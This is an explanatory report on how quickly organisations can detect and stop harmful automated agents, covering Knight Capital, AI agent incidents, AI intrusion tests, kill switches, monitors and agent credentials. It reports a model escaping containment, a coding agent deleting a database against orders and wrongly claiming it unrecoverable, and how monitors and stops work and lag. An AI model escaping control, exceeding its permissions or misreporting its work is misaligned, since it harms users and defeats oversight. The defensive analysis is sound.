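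Suppose a faulty agent deletes 50 customer records a minute. The alert comes after 10 minutes, the on-call engineer takes 15 minutes to decide what to do, and cutting off the agent's access takes another 5. The company loses 1,500 records. If ten agents share the fault, it loses 15,000, and the team would have to detect the problem, decide and cut off access within 3 minutes to limit the loss to 1,500.

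The formula assumes that damage happens at a steady rate and that there is always more to damage. If the company had only 400 records, they would all be gone after eight minutes, before the alert. A faster engineer would then save nothing, and the company would need to prevent the deletion or have a backup.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented example involves ordinary trading software rather than AI. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the exchanges. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

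A Knight technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. Old code on the eighth kept sending orders to the market after customers' orders had been filled. The program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10.2 million a minute.

That rate is an average, and Knight did not lose the money steadily. Over the 45 minutes, it built up unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. These positions, which led to the loss, grew by about $148 million a minute. Each further minute increased the final loss, so the rate is a fair guide to what delay cost.

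Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the order program. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. But senior staff saw a large position growing when the market opened, so detection was not the main problem.

Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and stopping the program. The position had built up in an account that mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where it came from. The main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, so people had to watch it. It also did not display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept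 trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old code there too. A hurried repair can raise the rate of harm, which the formula treats as fixed.

Knight could have disconnected the program without knowing what was wrong with it. At its average rate of loss, five minutes of diagnosis cost about $51 million. Suppose a needless disconnection would have cost $1 million (an invented figure). Stopping first then made sense if the chance of a real fault was above 1 in 52, or about 2%, which few people would consider enough reason to disconnect.

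The same calculation shows why organisations can't stop everything whenever an alert appears. In the earlier data-loss example, only nine alerts in a thousand were real. That is below even Knight's threshold, and few organisations would lose money as fast as Knight's $10 million a minute. An automatic stop therefore needs a much more precise trigger than an ordinary alert.

### Stops that do not wait for a person

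The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already addressed this problem. It requires brokers to have controls to block orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, as well as orders that are clearly erroneous or duplicated. These checks run before an order reaches the exchange, so no one has to detect an unwanted position and decide in a hurry what to do about it.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. At the average rate, Knight's positions passed $2 million in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching a screen to enforce the limit. An automatic cap of $100 million on the whole firm's unwanted positions would have taken effect after about 41 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to positions, the cap would have held the loss to around $7 million.

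The rule had been in force for about a year when the program failed. Knight had reviewed its compliance by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. A reviewer who lists existing controls can easily repeat this mistake, because the list does not show which controls are missing. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

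Stock exchanges in the United States also have a broader automatic stop, the market-wide circuit breakers. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index halts trading for 15 minutes during most of the day, and a fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. These halts apply regardless of who is selling or why. They would not have helped Knight, because its orders moved 37 stocks by more than 10% without bringing down the market as a whole. An automatic stop protects only against what it measures, so one based on a company-wide total may miss an agent that ruins a single customer's account.

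### Where the time went in recent AI incidents

The formula is most useful for finding which delay to shorten. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model left a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

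About nine-tenths of the 168 minutes, or two and a half hours, came after the acknowledgement. Detecting the problem twice as fast would have saved less than eight minutes, whereas a working shutdown would have saved nearly all of the two and a half hours. In the misuse of Meta's account recovery tool, by contrast, nearly all the time passed before the company noticed.

| Incident | Time to detect | Time to decide and halt |
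|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Staff saw the position at the market's opening; unread emails began 89 minutes earlier | About 45 minutes |
| Meta's account recovery tool, 2026 | About 44 days | Same day |
| OpenAI research run, September 2026 | Up to 15 minutes | About two and a half hours |

An AI agent can finish doing damage before anyone has time to respond. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing the agent, even though he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The deletion was complete by the time Lemkin found out, so no on-call team could have limited it. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he got it back. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate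 from live ones. That is a better fix than a faster alert, because an agent working on a test copy can't reach the customers' data.

Recovery can also take much longer than the harmful action, and the formula leaves out recovery time. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had deleted and recreated part of a cloud system in December 2025, leaving a service unavailable for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. Amazon has an interest in defending its own product, but its explanation is compatible with the agent having made the choice, since broad permissions allow a destructive action without causing it.

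The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best-known case of attackers gaining speed. Anthropic said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. By its estimate, the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. At the peak of the attack, the model made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" but soon corrected the error, which would greatly inflate the result of any formula that multiplies by the request rate.

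At two requests a second, an attacker can make 3,600 requests before a defender who needs 30 minutes responds. Most requests do little harm on their own, so this is a count of opportunities to do harm. The attackers had slow steps too. An agent that needs its operator's approval has to wait while the operator sleeps. Anthropic also found that login details the model listed as obtained sometimes did not work, so people had to check its results. Only Anthropic had the full logs, and it had some commercial reason to present its model as capable and its monitoring as effective, though admitting that criminals or spies had misused its product also reflected badly on it.

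### What the UK network test adds

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published better evidence on how long a whole intrusion takes. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with many standard defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

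Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts, times and costs:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Headlines quoted GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better basis for planning, though a careful defender should also prepare for the fast run. The median cost is about $11 per hour of work, far less than the wage of anyone qualified to attack a company network. All twelve runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. That would still be enough for an attacker who can afford a second attempt.

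Progress has been quick. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's earlier, easier network, which did have a planted route. The institute reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The test conditions, detailed in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), limit how far these results apply to a real company. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. Most importantly for response times, it had automated controls but no security team watching and responding.

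The test therefore shows how long the models needed when nobody interfered, but not whether a team would have noticed them. If an agent gained its foothold at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a run of median length would finish at about 9:24 the next morning, almost 48 hours before the staff came back on Monday. A review of alerts on the next working day would come too late to stop it. But if the agent set off an alert within the first hour, and an on-call engineer believed it and acted within another hour, the engineer could still stop the run with more than 13 of its 15.4 hours left.

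An agent that had to avoid attention might also need longer than one with no opponents. But the institute calls its results a lower bound on what the models can do. It plans to run separate tests for agents that start outside the network and agents that start with a foothold inside it. Reviewers would learn more about on-call response from a later version of the test with active defenders than from another success without them.

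### How fast intruders move after entry

Security companies usually quote a much shorter time, called breakout time, which is the interval between an intruder's first entry and the first move to another machine. At a conference in March 2026, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSousa, said it had fallen from more than ten minutes to under 30 seconds (Witts, 2026, *Humans Can’t Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn’t Try*). DeSousa, whose company sells security products that use AI, concluded that only AI could defend against AI attacks.

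DeSousa's figure is probably closer to a record than to a typical case. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025, with or without AI, at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells software for catching intruders, so it also benefits from alarming numbers, but it at least gives an average as well as an extreme.

Both figures are consistent with the 15.4 hours in the UK test, because an intruder can reach a second machine in seconds and still need most of a day to get to anything valuable. If a company keeps its payroll data on the first machine an intruder is likely to enter, breakout time hardly matters and the company has to stop the entry. The response team has longer than the headlines suggest if the valuable systems are several steps away. A company should base its response target on the shortest route to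 serious harm in its own systems, which it can't learn from a vendor's average.

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has no product to sell, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC said that AI gave attackers more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. This lends some support to the view that old defences still work if organisations apply them, although organisations have less time to do so.

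### Patch deadlines

A patch is a software update that corrects a security flaw. When one is published, attackers also learn that the flaw exists and where to look for it. Customers then need to install the update before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. For years, developing an exploit took enough skilled labour to make monthly deadlines for installing updates tolerable.

A company is exposed to a newly disclosed flaw from the day attackers start exploiting it until the day the company installs the patch. If it patches first, it is not exposed. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, estimated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. A company that took 30 days to patch throughout that period would have had no exposure to the average flaw in 2018–19 and 25 days of exposure in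 2023.

Mandiant earns money from responding to intrusions, and it studied only exploited flaws, which are a small minority of all flaws. The figures also predate capable AI agents, so agents cannot have caused the decline. Agents continue a trend that had already made the monthly deadline doubtful.

Of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant examined for 2023, attackers had used 97 before a patch existed. A shorter patching deadline reduces the exposure from such flaws but can't remove it.

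The number of flaws is also rising. The head of the NCSC, quoted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), says that large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had more than a thousand patched in a month. An administrator can install many fixes together, but it takes longer to check that the combined update does not break anything and to find a time to restart machines that people are using.

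On 3 November, officials still saw no increase in exploitation to match the number of flaws found. The NCSC's later report of more AI-assisted attacks does not necessarily conflict with this, because criminals may have used AI for attacks they would have carried out anyway. A reviewer can reasonably shorten patching deadlines without believing that exploitation has surged, because the harm from waiting to find out would fall on whoever patched last.

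On 1 December, in response to the UK network test, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency advised IT teams to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. Exposing less makes fast patching easier, because a company can patch 20 systems in an afternoon more easily than 2,000, and a system that outsiders cannot reach can usually wait a little longer.

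Patching in hours leaves little time for testing, and Knight's losses began with a software update that someone had installed incorrectly. Knight rolled the update out over several days, but nobody checked the eighth server. A program that compares what is running on each server could have found the difference in seconds. Companies that want to patch faster should automate checks like this first, because otherwise the risk from their own updates may replace the risk from attackers.

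### What defenders gain from automation

Defenders can use software to shorten all three delays. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central stop that tracks the research jobs in which OpenAI's models generate output, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the stop works. Monitoring models check the working model's reasoning and actions, and can raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that generates output checks the job's permission and rejects the request.

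The system temporarily stores earlier permission checks, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests that depend on it, which engineers call failing closed. This is the right choice for a stop mechanism, because otherwise a fault would remove the protection when someone might need it. The drawback is that one fault can interrupt a great deal of legitimate research.

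If OpenAI had been able to halt the September run 35 seconds after the acknowledgement, the total would have been under 19 minutes instead of 168. Detection would have taken almost all of that time. In 35 seconds, an agent takes one or two actions at the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, or makes 70 requests at a rate of two a second. The stop works only on models running in OpenAI's own research systems. It can't recall an email the agent has sent or end a program the agent has started on someone else's computer, and a company can't use it to stop an attacker's agent.

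A fast halt does little good if people spend an hour deciding to use it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a rule for that decision, which the company had in place in August 2026. Teams are expected to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Usually, work continues while an alert goes unanswered, so a tired or busy engineer delays any halt. Under OpenAI's rule, the work should pause if nobody answers. The September run continued for two and a half hours after someone had acknowledged the alert, which shows that such a rule still needs a machine to carry it out.

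Some stops don't need a human decision. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI's training jobs now end automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that watches for models trying to leave a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and only then alerts a person. This prevents harm from the attempts it recognises, but people still have to notice and stop the ones it misses, with the same delays as before, so the detection rate matters more than the speed.

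PayPal uses the same approach for some attacks. At the conference Witts reported on, its head of security said the company responds without human involvement when it has "100% certainty" that a pattern of activity is harmful. That figure is hard to take literally, but the principle is consistent with the Knight calculation. An automatic stop makes sense where false alarms are rare, or where a false alarm does little harm compared with a few minutes of damage. It is clearly suitable for locking one account for ten minutes, but not for shutting down a hospital's records system.

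People still have to decide the cases that software passes on, and these can arrive faster than people can review them. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing practice environments for training its models faster than it could vet them, and problems were beginning to appear faster than it could filter or fix them. Software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to rule on each one, and some reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April Anthropic froze changes to the environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of those in use. The freeze was expensive, but it was the one measure that certainly stopped the backlog from growing while people caught up.

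Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI puts it at roughly 20% of the computing power spent on the monitored model output. That may be cheap for a company running agents on customers' bank accounts, but it would be hard to justify for one using agents to sort holiday photographs.

Whether automation helps defenders more than attackers is still disputed. AI lets software makers find and correct flaws faster, and each correction protects every customer who installs it. But Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). There is reason to expect this, because an attacker whose agent crashes a server can try another one, while a defender's agent that crashes the payroll server causes the kind of outage it was supposed to prevent. The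 defender therefore has to test the agent, limit it and persuade colleagues to accept it. Some of that caution is worth keeping, but it lets attackers start earlier.

### Delays that bind an agent too

Unlike the delays discussed so far, a delay that the system imposes on whoever is acting can help the defender. Suppose a bank holds the first payment to any new payee for 24 hours. An agent with the customer's login can submit the payment in a second, but the money doesn't move until the next day, just as an agent has to wait out an iPhone's passcode lock. The bank loses nothing if it notices the fraud, decides to stop it and cancels the payment within that time.

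Another bank may have no hold, but its clerks usually process such payments the next morning. Its customers get the same protection as long as clerks do the work. If the bank gives the work to an agent, payments may leave within seconds, even though nobody decided to remove the delay. A reviewer can tell the two banks apart by asking what would happen if everyone involved worked instantly, since only the bank with a hold would still delay payments.

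An enforced delay helps only if somebody uses it. If the hold starts at 6 p.m. on a Saturday and nobody looks at held payments on Sundays, the fraud still succeeds a day later. The bank could count only working hours toward the hold. It could also refuse to release a payment until the customer confirms it, but that turns the hold into an approval, with the same weaknesses as other approvals. An agent can also submit more payments than staff can check before the hold runs out. Keeping unchecked payments on hold would solve that, but it would delay honest customers.

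The warning also has to reach a person. Many banks notify customers of a new payee by email, and an agent that sorts the customer's mailbox may file the message under "banking" before anyone reads it. The bank can instead send the notice to a phone app that the agent cannot open.

Cooling-off periods, during which a buyer may cancel a contract, depend more on human nature. The law or the contract fixes the period, so an agent can't shorten it, but the protection relies on the buyer regretting the purchase before the period ends. An agent that bought a two-year subscription feels no regret, and its user may not know about the subscription until the first bill arrives, after the right to cancel has expired. The period still helps users who are promptly told what their agents have bought.

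The verdicts below use the review procedure and are based mainly on the formula and incidents above. An organisation's central stop does not affect an outside agent's software, but other automatic limits restrict what that agent can do.

| Control | What makes the delay or stop | Outside agent | Delegated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit checked before each action | The system | Holds for whatever it measures | Holds if the agent cannot change it |
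| Central stop for the organisation's own agents | The system, once someone or something orders it | Does not apply | Holds for actions not yet taken |
| Payment hold | The system | Holds if someone checks before release | Holds if the notice reaches a person |
| Cooling-off period | The system, but a person must reconsider | Weakens: the victim must find out in time | Weakens: the user may not know about the purchase |
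| On-call response | People | Weakens: more happens before they act | Weakens, and fails for instant deletions |
| Alerts reviewed the next working day | People | Fails against an intrusion that takes hours | Weakens: it still finds slow, repeated errors |
| Monthly patch deadline | Attackers' slowness | Fails for exposed systems | Little change |

Exceptions are a common weak point in enforced delays. Banks let customers release urgent payments early, for example to complete a house purchase, and a company may let a manager skip the waiting period before a new supplier gets paid. If the exception requires a phone call to a known number, the delay still applies to an agent that has only the login. If it requires only ticking a box marked "urgent", the agent can bypass a 24-hour hold in about a second.

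## Repairing or replacing a control, and testing the result

Requiring a phone call instead of a ticked box repairs the exception to a payment hold without changing the rest of the hold. A control that weakens or fails under review often needs a larger change. Owners tend to start with a stricter version of the old control, such as a longer form or a harder puzzle, which is usually a mistake because it makes more work for honest people and very little for an agent.

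### Seven repairs

Seven kinds of repair cover most cases. They appear here in roughly the order a reviewer should consider them, and an organisation can combine them.

Removing the permission is the most reliable repair. An agent that cannot issue refunds cannot issue wrong ones, however fast it works. Removal disrupts no work if nobody needed the permission. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026 on agent identity, describes overly broad permissions as a long-standing problem for security teams. If people did need the permission, they may find a less secure way to get the work done. For example, an employee whose assistant can no longer open the sales database might give it their own password. NIST also warns that an agent with strict limits may still find forgotten credentials and use them.

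If the work has to continue, the owner can cap its value or effect. Caps tend to weaken over time because managers raise them more readily than they lower them. Customers complain when a cap makes them wait, but nobody notices the losses it prevents. A cap of $20,000 per calendar day also allows $40,000 within a few minutes around midnight. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period would prevent this.

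Making actions reversible works well for frequent, minor mistakes because nobody has to review each action beforehand. For example, deleted files can go to a bin that empties after 30 days. This fails if the agent can empty the bin, or if nobody checks it within that time. It also can't undo a disclosure, such as an agent sending a customer list to someone outside the company.

An enforced delay can protect against irreversible actions, such as a transfer abroad, if someone reviews them before they go through. It only suits work that can wait, and a hospital can't hold an urgent prescription until the next day.

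Requiring a physical act on a device that the agent cannot reach brings a person back into the decision. The act shows that someone is present, but not that they are paying attention, so it suits three approvals a day better than three hundred. It also rules out unattended work, which may be why the organisation wanted an agent.

Giving the agent its own identity, with narrow permissions that expire, lets the owner apply the other repairs to the agent alone. The owner can set a lower cap for the agent than for its user, and can tell from the log which of them acted. A separate identity prevents little harm directly, and it achieves nothing if the agent can still use its user's session.

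The last option is to keep the old control but label it as a delay. A CAPTCHA may be worth keeping because it stops simple scripts. The inventory should record roughly how long it delays an agent and which other control acts during that time. Without the label, a later reviewer may mistake the CAPTCHA for a barrier and remove the control that was protecting the site.

### Why agents need credentials of their own

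Agents today mostly use other people's credentials. NIST writes that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, which makes it hard to establish later who did what. Developers often use an API key instead, a secret string that a program sends with its requests. An API key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who has it can use it.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) collects figures on how common this is. Astrix Security examined 5,205 open-source programs that connect agents to outside tools and found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on long-lived keys or tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, the token system involved in the Salesloft Drift thefts. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in publicly visible configuration files for such programs, 2,117 of them valid. Both companies sell credential-management products, but even a small fraction of the valid secrets could do serious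 damage.

An OAuth token can already be limited to certain actions and set to expire within minutes. An extension called DPoP ties the token to a private key that the program holds, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. DPoP might have protected Drift's customers, unless the thieves had also stolen the key. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens.

Passkeys work well for people, but they don't suit an agent working unattended, because every use requires a human gesture and a program cannot enrol a passkey by itself. An agent working overnight would stop at its first login and wait for someone to touch the device. If software could make the gesture, websites would lose their evidence that a person was present.

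### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan proposes a system that drops the passkey's gesture for routine work but keeps the passkey's other advantages. A separate program, the authenticator, holds private keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each agent and service. The agent never receives a key.

Before the agent can log in anywhere, a person uses an ordinary passkey to sign a mandate. The mandate lists the services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need fresh approval and when the permission ends. For example, a developer might let an agent propose changes to one software project until Friday, but require approval before it publishes anything. When the agent asks to propose a change, the authenticator checks the mandate and signs the request without involving the developer. When the agent asks to publish, the authenticator sends a summary to the developer's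 phone, and any approval covers only that action. The service checks the signatures and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

The agent can't choose which website a signature is for. The program that runs the agent takes the address from the live connection, much as a browser does for a passkey. If prompt injection leads the agent to a fake site, the agent has no key that works there. An agent may hand part of its task to another agent only if the mandate allows delegation, and the second agent's permissions can't be broader than the first's.

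Nobody has yet built the full system, so its speed and ease of use are unmeasured. Ganesan judges that it would have blocked three of five known incidents and contained the other two. Ganesan chose the incidents and based these verdicts on reasoning.

Parts of the design still depend on people. One of the five incidents was a worm called Shai-Hulud, which stole developers' tokens and republished itself in their packages. Ganesan expects the authenticator to block it partly because a person would have to approve each publication. Anthropic's testers refused only about 14% of dangerous commands, so this protection would probably work only if approval requests were rare. Ganesan acknowledges that approval fatigue needs study. Someone with administrator rights on the computer could also defeat the check on which program is asking for a signature. A misled agent could still misuse any service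 its mandate covers.

### Signed requests and payment mandates

Agents could also identify themselves to websites. Ganesan describes AAuth, a draft protocol in which each agent signs every request with its own key. A website that checks the signature against the matching public key learns which agent sent the request and that nobody altered it on the way. The website could then admit a known shopping assistant without a CAPTCHA, and block only that agent if it misbehaved.

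Signatures identify only the agents whose operators choose to sign their requests. An unsigned request might come from a person or an outside agent, so the website needs its other controls as much as before. A signature also doesn't settle whether to accept a request; *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares an identity layer to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

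One proposal for filling that gap, from Cloud Security Alliance's *Rethinking Authorization for the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), is for software to interpret an agent's plan and then grant short-lived permissions for that plan alone. The article sets a target of 300 milliseconds for interpreting 95% of plans but reports no system that meets it. Unlike a cap on refunds, the method also relies on the agent's report of its plan, which may be wrong if prompt injection has misled the agent.

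Work on payments is further along. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) defines a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the customer is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate, which covers the payment. Both have receipts, and the parties can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes a case where the user sets limits and leaves. The agent later fills a basket, the shop produces a signed checkout and asks for a mandate, and the agent supplies one whose limits fit the purchase. This is weaker than dynamic linking because the absent user has approved a range of purchases rather than a single payment to a single payee.

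The Fortune article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) illustrates what can go wrong without such records. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task. The user may have approved the agent's access to the account weeks earlier, and that access still permits purchases.

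Luitel proposes that the agent company turn each user request into limits that other companies can check, show the limits to the user for approval, and sign them. Every request would include a reference for the task. The retailer would check the limits before taking any money, so it would refuse to sell the shirt.

According to Luitel, AP2 meets some of these requirements but does not specify who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence. AP2 is also optional. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, part of a wider protocol for online shopping, the mandates are active only when both the shop and the platform support them. A shop that doesn't support them could still sell the shirt, leaving the user with three accurate but unconnected records.

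### What is in use and what is only proposed

PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* reports that Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops passkey standards. The alliance announced two groups on 28 April 2026. The alliance says one is working on how users delegate actions to agents, and that members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chaired it at launch. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the other, which deals with payments. Companies of this size can put a standard into use quickly. However, AP2 does not settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, and these companies have a financial interest in the answer.

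NIST is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked for comments between February and April on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST published a second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still asks for advice on the project's scope and on whether a demonstration is the right way to proceed.

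The first phase would cover agents inside organisations, where someone controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not resolve the dispute over the shirt. Luitel also describes a Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, which Mark Warner introduced in July. The bill would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user had delegated authority to an agent. It would not expressly require evidence that links the records of different companies.

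| Measure | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limited, expiring tokens (OAuth) | In use, though many agent tools still rely on long-lived keys |
| Tokens tied to a private key (DPoP) | Published standard, available now |
| Company directories that give each agent an identity | On sale from Microsoft and others |
| Payment mandates (AP2) | Published specification, optional for shops and platforms |
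| Signed requests (AAuth) | Draft |
| FIDO standards for agents | In preparation |
| Agent Authenticator | Design only |
| NIST project on agent identity | Scope still under discussion |

A company repairing its controls this month can use the measures in the first three rows, and AP2 with partners that support it. It should not base a repair on anything below the AP2 row.

### A refund desk from start to finish

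Suppose an online shop takes 3,000 orders a day, averaging $60 each, and accepts returns for 30 days. About 90,000 orders worth $5.4 million are then open for refund at any time. Six clerks issue around 240 refunds a day between them, worth $14,400. (All the figures for this shop are invented.)

The shop has three controls. Clerks log in with a password and a code that arrives in the support mailbox. Each morning, the manager gets an automatic alert listing the clerks who issued more than 50 refunds the day before. A supervisor must click a button to approve any refund above $500, and about three refunds a day need this approval. The shop recently gave the clerks an AI assistant that reads the support mailbox and issues refunds through their sessions.

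The owner's worst case is a dishonest clerk who issues 50 refunds of $500, stopping there to avoid the alert. That would cost $25,000 a day, or $150,000 if all six clerks did it. But the alert doesn't block refunds and arrives the next morning, so it limited losses only because clerks work slowly and want to keep their jobs.

The refund software doesn't limit how fast refunds are issued. Suppose 1,000 of the open orders, together worth $700,000, exceed $500. At two refunds a second, an agent could refund the other 89,000 in just over 12 hours, which would cost the shop $4.7 million. If the supervisor also approved every refund above $500, the loss would reach the full $5.4 million. The loss couldn't exceed that, because the software blocks a second refund on the same order. That rule was the only firm limit on the shop's losses, but nobody had listed it as a control.

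Much of this money would go to honest customers' cards, and some of those customers would return it. The figure is therefore an upper bound, not a forecast, but it is the right one to compare with a cap.

| Control | Assumption | Verdict | Repair | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login code | Only a clerk reads the mailbox | Weakens against an outside agent, fails with the assistant | A security key for each clerk, and a separate login for the assistant that expires after each shift | Does every clerk login without a key fail? Does the assistant's login stop working when the shift ends? |
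| Alert at 50 refunds | Clerks are slow and fear the alert | Fails as a limit | A cap of $20,000 on all refunds in any 24 hours | Does the cap hold at any request rate, and with every account in use? |
| Approval above $500 | Requests are few and the supervisor reads them | Holds against a few requests, weakens if the assistant sends many | Approval on the supervisor's phone for one order, amount and card, at most 15 times a day | Does changing the amount cancel the approval? Does an unanswered request stay unpaid? |

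The payment system enforces the $20,000 cap, and only the manager can raise it, using a security key. Within that cap, the assistant is limited to $100 per refund and $4,000 in any 24 hours, so a fault in the assistant can't use up the whole desk's allowance. The shop keeps the 50-refund alert but relabels it to say that it finds slow errors and doesn't stop any refunds.

The largest possible loss in 24 hours falls from $5.4 million to $20,000, or $4,000 if only the assistant goes wrong. Once refunds reach the cap, the detection and response times in the harm formula no longer affect that day's loss, but they still matter over a weekend. Between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, someone misusing the desk could use the full allowance three times and take $60,000. The shop therefore also messages the manager's phone when refunds reach the cap, which keeps the loss at $20,000 if the manager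 responds the same day.

Staff run the acceptance tests on a copy of the system with made-up orders. They submit refunds totaling more than the cap, first slowly, then as fast as the software accepts them, and finally from every account at once. The last test matters because the system may approve two simultaneous refunds that each fit under the cap but together exceed it. Staff also switch off the program that enforces the cap, to confirm that refunds then stop.

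The shop should decide what counts as a pass before it runs the tests, and repeat the tests when the payment software changes. It should also repeat the login test whenever someone connects the assistant to another service. A new connection could, for instance, give the assistant access to account recovery emails, which would undo the first repair even if nobody had changed the login system.

### What the repairs cost

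A control also needs to be tested for its effect on honest users. The shop can run last year's refunds through the new cap to see how often it would have caused delays. Suppose refunds exceeded $20,000 on nine days, mostly just after Christmas, and the cap would have made 600 customers wait an extra day for their money. If each delay costs the shop $5 in phone calls and lost goodwill, the cap would cost $3,000 a year.

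Suppose also that a serious misuse of the desk would cost $100,000 on average without the cap and $20,000 with it. The cap saves $80,000 per incident, so it pays for itself if there is at least one incident about every 27 years. The manager could avoid most of the delays by raising the cap to $35,000 for the week after Christmas, but the largest possible daily loss that week would also rise to $35,000.

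The changes also make things harder for some clerks and customers. A clerk who has difficulty using their hands may not be able to press a security key reliably. The shop should offer that clerk an equally secure device that they can use, since going back to emailed codes would bring back the original weakness. Customers whose refunds exceed $100 must now wait for a clerk, and those who write in overnight must wait until the assistant's next shift.

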